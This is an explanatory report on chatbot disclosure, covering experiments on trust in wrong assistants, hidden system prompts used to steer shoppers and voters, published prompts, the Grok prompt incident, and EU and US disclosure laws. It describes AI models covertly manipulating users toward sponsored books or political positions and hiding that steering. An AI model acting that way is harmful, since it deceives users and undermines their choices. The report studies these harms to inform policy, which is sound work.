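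### Learning from an assistant's record

People can also judge an assistant by how often it has been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI assistant running on GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

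In the first four discussions, the assistant was always right for some participants, always wrong for others and, in the first two experiments, right half the time for a third group. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, and others got no feedback. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how many participants adopted the assistant's answer to that question.

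| | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to whether people followed it. In the third experiment, more people followed the consistently wrong assistant (48%) than the consistently right one (38%), but that gap could easily be chance. With feedback, people learned to tell the two apart. Most followed the assistant from the beginning, so they didn't need to see a good record before trusting it. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained".

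The percentages are lower in the third experiment because participants were harder to persuade on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, participants were unsure about this question, and the assistant's answer was correct about half the time. In the third, it was the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

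In the third experiment, feedback cut people's mistakes from 48% to 21% when the assistant had a bad record, but raised them from 38% to 67% when it had a good one. Averaged over both assistants, people were wrong about equally often with feedback (44%) and without it (43%). The feedback had taught them something true about the assistant's past, but the researchers then made it start misleading them. An assistant that is usually right will normally stay that way, so trust based on its record should help people more in daily life than it did here, though it won't protect them if the assistant's instructions have changed.

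### How a record differs from a warning

A warning gives people someone else's conclusion about a model, while feedback on its answers lets them reach their own. A warning can protect people starting with the first message, and it can cover questions that will never be settled, but its value depends on whether its author knew the truth and was honest. Feedback is harder to misrepresent because people see the model's errors for themselves, but they need to see several errors and have a reliable source of correct answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a career or a diet may wait years for the result, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

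The instructions in these experiments included a mild warning, much like the small print under many chatbots. They told participants that "The advisor may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. Everyone read this, so the experiments can't show what difference it made. But in the second experiment, nearly nine out of ten people still switched from their own answer to that of an assistant that had been wrong every time.

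People sometimes noticed errors without drawing conclusions from them. In the third experiment, people who got no feedback sided with the assistant in 81% of early disagreements when it argued for the right answer, but only 48% when it argued for the wrong one. By the fifth question, however, whether the assistant had argued for right or wrong answers earlier made no difference to how many people followed it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to decide that the assistant was unreliable.

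People also followed bad advice from an assistant they rated as unreliable. In the first experiment, people who received feedback gave the consistently wrong assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them accepted its last answer. They were unsure about that question, and the assistant offered a fluent explanation.

People also can't tell from an assistant's record why it is wrong. In the first experiment, people who had the consistently wrong assistant thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to be following instructions to mislead them (5.9). It was following such instructions, and an intent disclosure could have told people so before the first question.

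A fourth experiment suggests that people learn more readily from an AI's record than from a person's. All participants got feedback, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, 90% followed the AI if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers often didn't understand the answers they had to defend, and one may have been right about a physics puzzle but given a silly reason.

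The questions were mostly puzzles that nobody had strong feelings about, and the researchers paid nothing for correct answers. The first three experiments also used only students at one American university. People may be more careful when a mistake would cost them money, or more stubborn when the subject is political.

### Less influence and better judgement

People who ignore everything a chatbot writes avoid being misled by it, but they also learn nothing from it. A *well-calibrated description* lowers trust only where trust is misplaced. To test whether a warning does this, researchers would need to give it to users of a trustworthy model and users of an untrustworthy one, then compare each group with users of the same model who got no warning.

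None of these experiments compared the effect of a warning on a manipulative or inaccurate model's influence with its effect on a truthful model's influence. Smith and colleagues tested their notices only on a manipulative chatbot. Orchinik and Rand, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr in Britain, used only chatbots instructed to change people's political views. DiGiuseppe and Robison used a model instructed to be truthful, and their warning still reduced its influence. Jones and colleagues compared accurate and inaccurate assistants, but they varied whether people received feedback, not what people read about the assistant.

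The missing comparison matters because a warning that weakens all persuasion equally can do more harm than good. Suppose ten conversations each move someone's belief by 10 points, nine towards the truth and one away from it. The net gain is 80 points, and a warning that halves every shift reduces it to 40. If only three of the ten conversations led towards the truth, the same warning would reduce a net loss of 40 points to 20. Such a warning helps only if the model misleads people more than it informs them, once more serious errors are given more weight.

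Persuasive conversations may also be rare in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) followed 3,160 people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. For eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation (0.36). The researchers think the effect was small because the subject seldom came up. A permanent warning on such a chatbot would mostly appear above conversations that involved no attempt at persuasion, so any distrust it caused would mainly affect ordinary answers. However, the study covered only one political issue, and a chatbot that sells products might have many more chances to persuade users.

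A general warning is also the same for good and bad models, so users can't learn from it which kind they have. It can only prompt them to look harder and rely on what they already know. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that this often isn't enough. When people were about 50% confident in their own answer, the assistant was almost as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth. At 90% confidence, the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. People are therefore worst at spotting falsehoods on the questions they are least sure about, which they also have the most reason to ask.

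Specific warnings could work better than general ones if they are accurate. A notice that appears only on manipulative replies, as in DISARM, at least gives people a way to tell bad advice from good. Smith and colleagues could test this by giving some participants an honest chatbot with the same interface and checking whether they still took its advice. The researchers could also put false warnings on some honest replies, to measure how much good advice people reject for each manipulative reply they resist.

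## System prompts that users do not see

Smith and colleagues could flag a chatbot's manipulative replies because they had written its system prompt. Ordinary users can't see the system prompt, and a deployer can rewrite it without changing anything on their screen.

### How instructions reach a model

After training a model on text, a developer trains it further to answer questions, refuse some requests and respond in a certain manner, a stage called *post-training*. Some developers publish rules for how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its *Model Spec* (2025).

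A shop or campaign that wants a chatbot usually pays to use a developer's model through an *API*, a connection that lets its software send text to the model and get replies. Each time a user writes something, the software sends the model the deployer's instructions and the conversation so far. It also marks who wrote each part, because OpenAI wants its models to give some authors more authority than others.

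OpenAI's models should give priority to OpenAI's fixed rules, then to any instructions the company adds for a particular product or group of users, then to the deployer's instructions (OpenAI calls deployers "developers"), and finally to the user's. If a shopper's request conflicts with the shop's instructions, the model should follow the shop's unless one of OpenAI's rules forbids it. OpenAI acknowledges that users "may not be aware of any developer or system messages" and that their goals may differ from the deployer's. OpenAI can also add messages that deployers don't see.

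### An "impartial" assistant with a favourite brand

Suppose an online shop advertises its chatbot as "your impartial guide to headphones". The manufacturer Orvo has paid the shop, so the shop uses the system prompt to instruct the model to recommend Orvo products first and not to mention this instruction. A customer asks for running headphones under £80. The chatbot suggests an Orvo pair and says, truthfully, that they resist sweat and have a long battery life. It leaves out a cheaper pair that reviewers prefer.

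The false statement is in the advertisement. Every sentence the customer reads in the chat is true, and a label saying that the assistant is an AI would be true too. The customer can't detect the bias by reading the conversation more carefully, because an impartial assistant might also have recommended Orvo to this runner. The bias would show up only in the prompt or in the recommendations made to many customers.

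### What hidden instructions did to shoppers

Researchers at Princeton University built something close to this shop for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of real Kindle titles, which they would receive after the study. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have taken a sponsored one 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

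| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 18.3% to 26.5% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 22.5% to 31.2% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 56.4% to 65.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 50.6% to 60.4% |
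| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 35.9% to 45.5% |

The two chatbots in the second and third rows looked the same to users, but the one told to persuade got more than twice as many people to choose a sponsored book. The chatbot told to hide its steering had about half the effect of the persuading chatbot without that instruction, measured as the increase over the 20% expected by chance. But only 14.6% of its users reported noticing any bias.

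The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Given the uncertainty in the two figures, they probably removed no more than about a third of the chatbot's effect, whereas the intent disclosure in the British political experiment removed about half. Perhaps shoppers are used to seeing "Sponsored" beside a product and don't mind buying it if it suits them. They also had little to lose from a bad choice, because the e-book was free.

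### Prompts and training in political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared different instructions on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random, then compared people's final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

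The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and moved opinion by 8.34 points out of 100. The most effective prompt told it to focus on facts and evidence, and moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more. Some prompts based on psychological theories, including one that had the model recast its case in moral terms, did worse than the basic one. All eight prompts told the model to persuade, so the 27% compares two ways of giving that instruction. The bookshop experiment is a better guide to the effect of a deployer giving it at all.

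Post-training can matter more than the prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025, that differed only in OpenAI's post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive.

The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With a small model that anyone can download, this raised the persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a far larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

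Models were often less accurate when they were more persuasive. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. The errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, because explicitly telling a model to make things up produced more false claims but did not significantly increase persuasion. More likely, a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. These models all date from May 2025 or earlier, so the accuracy figures may not hold for newer ones.

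### A neutral manner with a hidden side

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned participants to discuss American defence spending with one of three chatbots. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, but not that it might have instructions to argue for one side. One chatbot had instructions to remain neutral. The other two had instructions to "persuasively convince the user" to cut or raise the budget, using the language of careful public spending without naming fiscal conservatism.

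Before and after the conversation, people rated their spending preference from 1 (cut substantially) to 8 (increase substantially). The average fell by 0.44 with the chatbot that argued for cuts and by 0.25 with the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for more spending. Only the chatbot that argued for more spending had a significantly different effect from the neutral one, with a gap of 0.43 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

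Wise and colleagues conclude that framing an issue around people's values is enough to influence them. Their design can't show this, because both chatbots that used the framing were also told to persuade. The prompts also didn't give the chatbots a common set of facts, so the chatbots may have differed in content as well as framing. The final sample was small, at 336 people, after 178 of the 514 recruited dropped out or didn't complete the required six exchanges.

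The study also reports that some people moved away from the chatbot's position when it clashed with their politics. Among conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 of 35 ended up wanting more spending. But so did 9 of 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot. A difference of three people is very weak evidence of a backlash. The study is better evidence that one paragraph of hidden instructions can change which way people lean after a polite conversation about the budget.

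### What OpenAI promises, and to whom

Some of OpenAI's commitments depend on who runs the chatbot, while others cover every use of its models. One of the latter is a commitment not to allow the models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. It includes no test for distinguishing salesmanship from manipulation.

Some commitments cover only OpenAI's own consumer products. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The *Model Spec* of October 2025 encourages but does not require deployers who rent the models to follow the principles for OpenAI's own products, including openness about important rules. A person could therefore use the same model in ChatGPT and in a shop's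 chatbot with different assurances about its instructions.

OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that an explicit instruction can override. It argues that making the instruction explicit keeps the change "transparent and legible". This is true when users ask for a one-sided answer themselves. But users cannot see an instruction in a deployer's hidden prompt, even though it is explicit to the model.

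OpenAI answers worries about deployers by saying that anyone who wants a transparent service can use ChatGPT, and that deployers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. The second argument works for restrictions that users notice, such as a chatbot that refuses to answer. It works less well for hidden steering, because customers won't leave over a bias they haven't noticed. In the bookshop experiment, people who used the chatbots were more satisfied than people who used the search page, even when the chatbot was pushing sponsored books.

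The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on written rules alone. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they steered people, so GPT-5.2 seems to have followed the instruction to steer people covertly about as well as the other four. Either OpenAI doesn't count such covert steering as manipulation, or the model didn't follow the company's rules. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*, partly because training can't cover every situation.

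OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes reorganising it around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include honesty, which covers being truthful about what the model does, and human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. The Orvo assistant would violate both. But deployers still direct their own applications within OpenAI's limits, and the values alone don't determine how much a shop may hide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

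### Which companies publish their prompts

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its consumer chatbots in August 2024 and promised to keep them up to date (Willison, 2024). Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, so they wouldn't help a customer of a shop that had built its assistant on Claude.

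xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started publishing after a scandal. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X, including in conversations about other subjects. xAI found that someone had changed Grok's prompt on May 14 without authorisation. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company explained that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against its own policies. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

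The company then put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and invited the public to comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the unauthorized change bypassed xAI's existing review. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to watch for problems around the clock.

OpenAI relies mainly on the *Model Spec* to tell people how it generally intends its models to behave, and promises to disclose more when it significantly changes a model's behaviour in other ways, such as through system messages. Neither lets people check the instructions behind a particular conversation.

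### What a published prompt can reveal

Users noticed the change to Grok's system prompt because the chatbot kept raising the same political subject in reply to unrelated questions. They wouldn't quickly notice a chatbot that recommended one brand of headphones slightly too often. Publishing system prompts is therefore most useful for subtle cases like this. Journalists, competitors and researchers can read a prompt on behalf of the many users who never will, and a public record of changes lets them see when a company altered its instructions.

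Publishing a system prompt only works if the published text is the one in use. Someone who can secretly edit a live prompt, as happened at xAI, can leave the public copy unchanged. A prompt also doesn't show what the model learned in training. The researchers gave both versions of GPT-4o the same instructions, so comparing their prompts would have revealed no difference. A deployer could also publish an innocent prompt in full while using a second model to pick the most persuasive of a dozen draft replies.

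Prompts can also be hard to interpret. Of the eight approaches that Hackenburg and colleagues tried, instructing the chatbot to give facts and evidence persuaded people most. It also made several models' claims less accurate, though most people would probably be reassured to read such an instruction.

Companies keep system prompts secret for two main reasons. The first is that a good prompt takes work, and competitors could copy it. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) describes prompts as the "secret sauce" of such products. The second is that knowing a chatbot's instructions might help people get around them. When Anthropic began publishing its prompts, ITPro reported this worry, but also the view that publication had not increased the threat much. VentureBeat noted that extracting hidden prompts had already become a hobby among people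 who try to break chatbots' restrictions. Secrecy therefore keeps ordinary customers uninformed more than it stops these people. The commercial reason is stronger, but it applies to how a prompt is written, and a shop can admit that it favours Orvo without revealing how its prompt does so.

### Full prompt, short summary or audited statement

For the Orvo customer, the most useful disclosure would be one sentence beside the chat window, such as "Orvo pays us to recommend its headphones". The full prompt might include several pages on returns, delivery times and rude customers, with the line about Orvo somewhere in the middle. A summary is easier to read, but the shop writes it and can leave Orvo out.

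Experiments don't yet show how much the full text adds for users, because the card in the British experiment combined a short summary with a quotation from the prompt. The quotation might make the summary more believable, or people might skip it. Researchers could find out by showing some participants only the summary and others only the prompt.

With an audited statement, the shop would keep the short sentence, but an outsider would check it. The auditor could read the prompt in confidence, to protect the shop's trade secrets. The auditor could also test the assistant, for example by asking it for running headphones a thousand times, with the manufacturers' names swapped at random, and counting how often it chose the pair labelled Orvo. This would detect a preference whether it came from the prompt, the training or a filter on the replies, even if the shop hadn't intended it.

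Large retailers can afford audits more easily than small ones. Audits also go out of date quickly, because a deployer can rewrite a prompt in minutes. To catch later rewrites, an auditor would need a complete log of prompt changes and permission to test the live assistant without notice.

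## Laws that require a chatbot to say it is an AI

If the headphone shop had customers in the European Union, the EU's disclosure law would entitle them to know that its assistant is an AI, but not that Orvo had paid for its recommendations. Several American states have passed similar laws for companion chatbots. Nearly all the notices in these laws are AI-identity labels. In the British campaign experiment, such a label had no detectable effect on persuasion, but an intent disclosure roughly halved it.

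### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The information must be clear and must reach people no later than their first interaction.

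The duty has two exceptions. Providers need not inform people when it is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. The duty also doesn't apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI used undercover, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act shortly beforehand but did not delay the rule for chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers got extra time only for the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with that duty.

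A provider is any company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, even if another company trained the model. A shop that had an assistant built on a rented model and put its own brand on it would probably be the provider. If the shop used a supplier's finished chatbot without changing it, the supplier would be the provider, and the shop would have no duty under this part of Article 50. A company can also become a provider by modifying someone else's system and offering it as its own. The Commission's example is training on new data, so it is unclear whether writing a new system prompt would be enough.

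National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone affected can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. Researchers in the EU who follow the usual ethical rules can therefore still introduce an AI as a person, as in several of the experiments on labels.

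### What counts as telling people

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

According to the guidelines, a banner beside the chat window would be enough, or an opening message in which the chatbot identifies itself as an AI. It is not enough to include a line in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant", or put up a general notice that services on a website use AI. On the telephone, a spoken statement at the start would be enough, but a distinctive tone alone would not.

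The Commission interprets the exception for obvious cases as covering only situations with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant that only professional programmers can use qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, but a help-desk chatbot does not. General awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough, because people may still fail to recognise one. Providers must also consider children, elderly people and others who might find it harder to recognise an AI.

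Most chatbots open to the public will therefore need a label, even though most of their users could do without it. In the British experiment, 98% of people who saw no notice still knew they had talked to an AI. The other 2% would amount to 20,000 of every million users, though some of them may have answered carelessly.

One prominent notice before the first conversation will usually be enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as chatbots that give health or financial advice, companion chatbots, and systems that deal with children. The chatbot must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

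Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should disclose not only that they are AI but also "the person on whose behalf they are acting". That comes close to naming a sponsor. However, the guidelines base this on a sentence in Article 50 that mentions only the AI, so a court might not agree that the law requires the second disclosure. It also wouldn't help much in the headphones example, because an agent could truthfully name the shop and leave out Orvo.

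The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, which the Commission and the AI Board (a body of national representatives) have judged adequate. It covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content but not the notice that a chatbot gives its users, so companies with chatbots have to work out their own methods from the guidelines.

Another part of Article 50 covers written arguments. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check doesn't count as review. A pressure group could publish an AI-written article about drug imports without a label if a knowledgeable editor had properly examined it and the group took editorial responsibility for it.

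### Political advertisements must name their sponsor

The EU requires much more information about political advertising. Regulation 2024/900 requires every political advertisement to carry a label that identifies it as one, names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and states which election or proposed law it concerns. A longer notice shows how much was paid and whether the money came from outside the EU. These rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

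Online advertisements targeted using personal data must also come with an explanation of how the audience was chosen. Suppose a housing campaign pays a social network to show an advertisement to tenants under 30. A tenant who sees it must be able to find out that the campaign aimed it at young tenants, what kinds of personal data the campaign used to find them, why it chose those criteria, and whether an AI system did the targeting.

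A reader who sees the words "political advertisement" also learns that somebody is trying to influence them. Of all the notices in these laws, this label is closest to an intent disclosure. It does not have to state what the sponsor wants the reader to believe, but the advertisement itself usually makes that clear.

It is less clear whether a campaign's chatbot would need such a label. The regulation's definition of political advertising covers messages spread "by any means" and includes work that a campaign does itself. However, the duty to add the label falls on publishers, defined as businesses that provide advertising services. A party that runs a chatbot on its own website may not have a publisher in this sense.

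The regulation also suits fixed messages better than conversations. It provides for a public archive that keeps each online advertisement for seven years, whereas a chatbot writes new arguments for every voter. The targeting rules cover how a campaign selects its audience, but a chatbot can start with no information about a voter and adapt its arguments during the conversation, for example after she mentions that she worries about her rent.

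### Four American laws on companion chatbots

In the United States, the states have acted first, mostly on companion chatbots, which people treat as friends or partners. By June 2026, eleven states had laws on them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced that year.

New York's law came into force first. Its definition of a companion, reproduced in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a personal dialogue. The next two laws were California's *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) and Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026). Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 on March 24, 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts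 Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares the bill's provisions with those of California and Oregon.

| | New York | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Designed to simulate a relationship, with all three features above | Able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Much as in New York | Able to sustain a relationship |
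| When all users must get a notice | Always | If a reasonable person would mistake it for a human | If a reasonable person would mistake it for a human | Always |
| Content of the notice | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificial and not human | The output is artificial and not from a person | The chatbot is artificial and not human |
| Frequency | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Not specified | Not specified | At the start and every three hours |
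| Extra notices for minors | None | AI disclosure, then a reminder every three hours that also suggests a break | AI disclosure, then a reminder every three hours that also suggests a break | At the start and every hour |
| When the rules for minors apply | No separate rule | The operator knows the user is a minor | The operator knows or has reason to believe it | The operator knows, or the chatbot is aimed at minors |
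| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured people, at least $1,000 per violation | Lawsuits by injured people, at least $1,000 per violation | Consumer Protection Act, including private lawsuits |

California and Washington base their definitions on what a system can do, so the Future of Privacy Forum thinks their laws could cover tutoring programs and general-purpose chatbots that nobody sells as companions. However, all four laws exclude ordinary customer service and would almost certainly not cover the headphone assistant.

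California and Oregon also reverse the EU's default, which is that a provider must give notice unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. In California, an operator must notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. The operator of an app that plainly advertises AI friends might therefore conclude that it doesn't need to notify its adult users. New York and Washington would require the same app to give notice.

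Users will see these reminders less often than the laws might suggest. If a 14-year-old in Washington talks to a companion for two and a half hours, an operator that knows the user's age must show a notice at the start and again after one and two hours. In California, the operator would have to disclose that the companion is an AI, but the chat would end before the three-hour reminder was due. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) allows operators to limit the opening notice to once a day, so a New Yorker who opened an app six times in a day for 20 minutes each might see it only once. It is also unclear how long a break must be to end a "continuing" conversation in California. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of someone who leaves for a few minutes to use the bathroom.

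Some provisions restrict what the chatbot itself can say. A notice that the user is talking to an AI would have little effect if the chatbot then insisted it was human. Washington State requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. Oregon requires similar measures for users who are probably minors. Oregon's measures must also cover claims that the chatbot is sentient and false statements about its identity, capabilities or training data.

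Both states also restrict ways of keeping minors in a conversation. In Oregon, operators must try to prevent a companion from using rewards to prolong use, or from acting lonely or hurt when a young user wants to leave. The tactics Washington restricts include excessive praise and discouraging breaks. These rules limit how a companion can hold users' attention, which is likely its commercial aim, but they don't require operators to tell users about that aim. They also don't stop operators from using the same tactics on adults.

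The laws differ in who can enforce them. Under the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025), the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $15,000 for each day of a violation. Users can't sue under New York's law, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Users in California and Oregon can sue, but only if the violation has injured them. Someone who wasn't shown a reminder might find injury hard to prove, because experiments have found little difference in what people do with and without an AI-identity label. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice. Consumers there can sue for their actual losses, legal costs and a court order to stop the practice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

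### What the laws make known

Users learn from an AI-identity label only that a chatbot is an AI, and they might have other questions about it. The table sorts the duties by the information they concern.

| Information | What the laws require |
|---|---|
| Identity: is it an AI? | A notice under Article 50 and all four state laws, with the exceptions described above |
| Professional status: is it a therapist or nurse? | Bans on false claims in Tennessee and Oregon |
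| Limits: what is it unsuitable for? | A warning in California that companions may not suit some minors; measures in Oregon against misleading minors about capabilities |
| Sponsor: who is behind it? | A label on political advertisements in the EU; for AI agents, the Commission's non-binding guidelines |
| Aim: what has someone instructed it to achieve? | No direct requirement for chatbots, though the EU's label for political advertisements implies an attempt to persuade |

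Tennessee bans AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. A separate Oregon law, in force since January 2026, aims to stop AI from posing as a human, particularly a nurse, according to JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI*. Such bans protect people from false credentials, which the results of *Artificial Influence?* suggest could be more persuasive than a human name alone.

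A ban on false titles doesn't stop a chatbot from behaving like a therapist without claiming to be one. An early version of the Washington bill would have addressed this by requiring a notice telling anyone seeking medical advice that the companion "is not a health care professional" and that they should not use it for such advice. The legislature left that requirement out of the notice section in the later version.

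The laws also require little information about a chatbot's limits. California's warning about minors is the same for every companion chatbot, so it can't help a parent choose between them. None of the notices has to include how often the model is wrong or which subjects it handles badly.

The largest omission in Article 50 is that it doesn't require a chatbot to disclose its aim. The campaign chatbot in the British experiment could have complied with its AI label alone, while following instructions to hide its goal. Article 50 also requires organisations that use emotion recognition systems to tell people that the system is operating, but the Commission explains that this duty doesn't include telling them its purpose.

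According to the Commission's guidelines, a system that complies with Article 50 can still break other laws, and EU consumer law already prohibits misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics. A shop that advertised an "impartial" guide while taking Orvo's money might well violate those consumer rules. But consumer law would not obviously help a voter, who isn't buying anything from the campaign.

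Lawmakers have practical reasons to start by requiring chatbots to say they are AI. The same sentence works for every chatbot, and an inspector can check it by opening the app. To check a statement of a chatbot's aims, someone has to read the system prompt or test the model, and a single prompt may contain dozens of aims, most of them harmless. A general duty to disclose "the chatbot's purpose" would probably produce statements such as "to help our customers", which are true but tell users nothing useful.

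Lawmakers could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring disclosure only when someone has paid for a recommendation or when a chatbot has instructions to change users' political opinions. The EU already makes advertisers reveal more than that, including who is behind a political advertisement and why it targets a particular audience. These facts are no easier to verify than an instruction in a prompt, but the regulation requires sponsors to supply accurate information about themselves and businesses to keep records for seven years.

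### The dispute over reminders

In an opinion paper in February 2026, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo objected to repeatedly reminding users that a companion chatbot isn't human. They argued that the reminders may distress isolated users or encourage people to disclose more to the chatbot. Someone who talks to a chatbot because nobody else will listen could find it painful to be reminded every few hours that no person is listening. Another user might confide more because a machine won't be shocked or gossip, although the company behind it may store everything they write.

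Their paper makes an argument without testing reminders, but some experiments bear on it. Rubin and colleagues found that people felt worse after a sympathetic reply if they thought an AI had written it, which makes the worry about distress more plausible. The evidence on how much people disclose is mixed. People in *Digital confessions* worried less about being judged by a chatbot, but those studied by Kleinert and colleagues wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI. All of these participants had only just met their partner, so their reactions are a poor guide to how someone would take a tenth reminder that their companion of a year is an AI.

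The reminders these laws require would also mainly reach the people the objection concerns. At three-hour intervals, only people who talk to a companion for hours at a time would see them, and some of those people are probably lonely. Lawmakers may have intended this, because these users also have the most to lose from an unhealthy attachment. But any harm from the reminders would be concentrated among vulnerable people.

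Supporters of identity notices can reply that the notices have purposes besides reducing a chatbot's influence. The Commission's guidelines also mention impersonation, deception, fraud and human dignity. A man who learns that the woman he has been writing to for a month is a program has reason to feel deceived, even if the program gave him good advice and changed none of his opinions. On this view, people are entitled to know who or what they are talking to, so an experiment that finds no effect on persuasion can't show that the notice is pointless.

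This is a good argument for a notice at the start and an honest answer whenever someone asks. It is a weaker argument for reminders, because a user who already knows that a companion is an AI is no longer being deceived about it. A reminder could still help a child, or someone confused after hours of role-play. But the Commission recommends reminders for companions partly because users may form emotional attachments or become dependent, and whether reminders prevent this is an empirical question. People in the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues felt close to a supposed AI, which gives some reason to doubt that they do.

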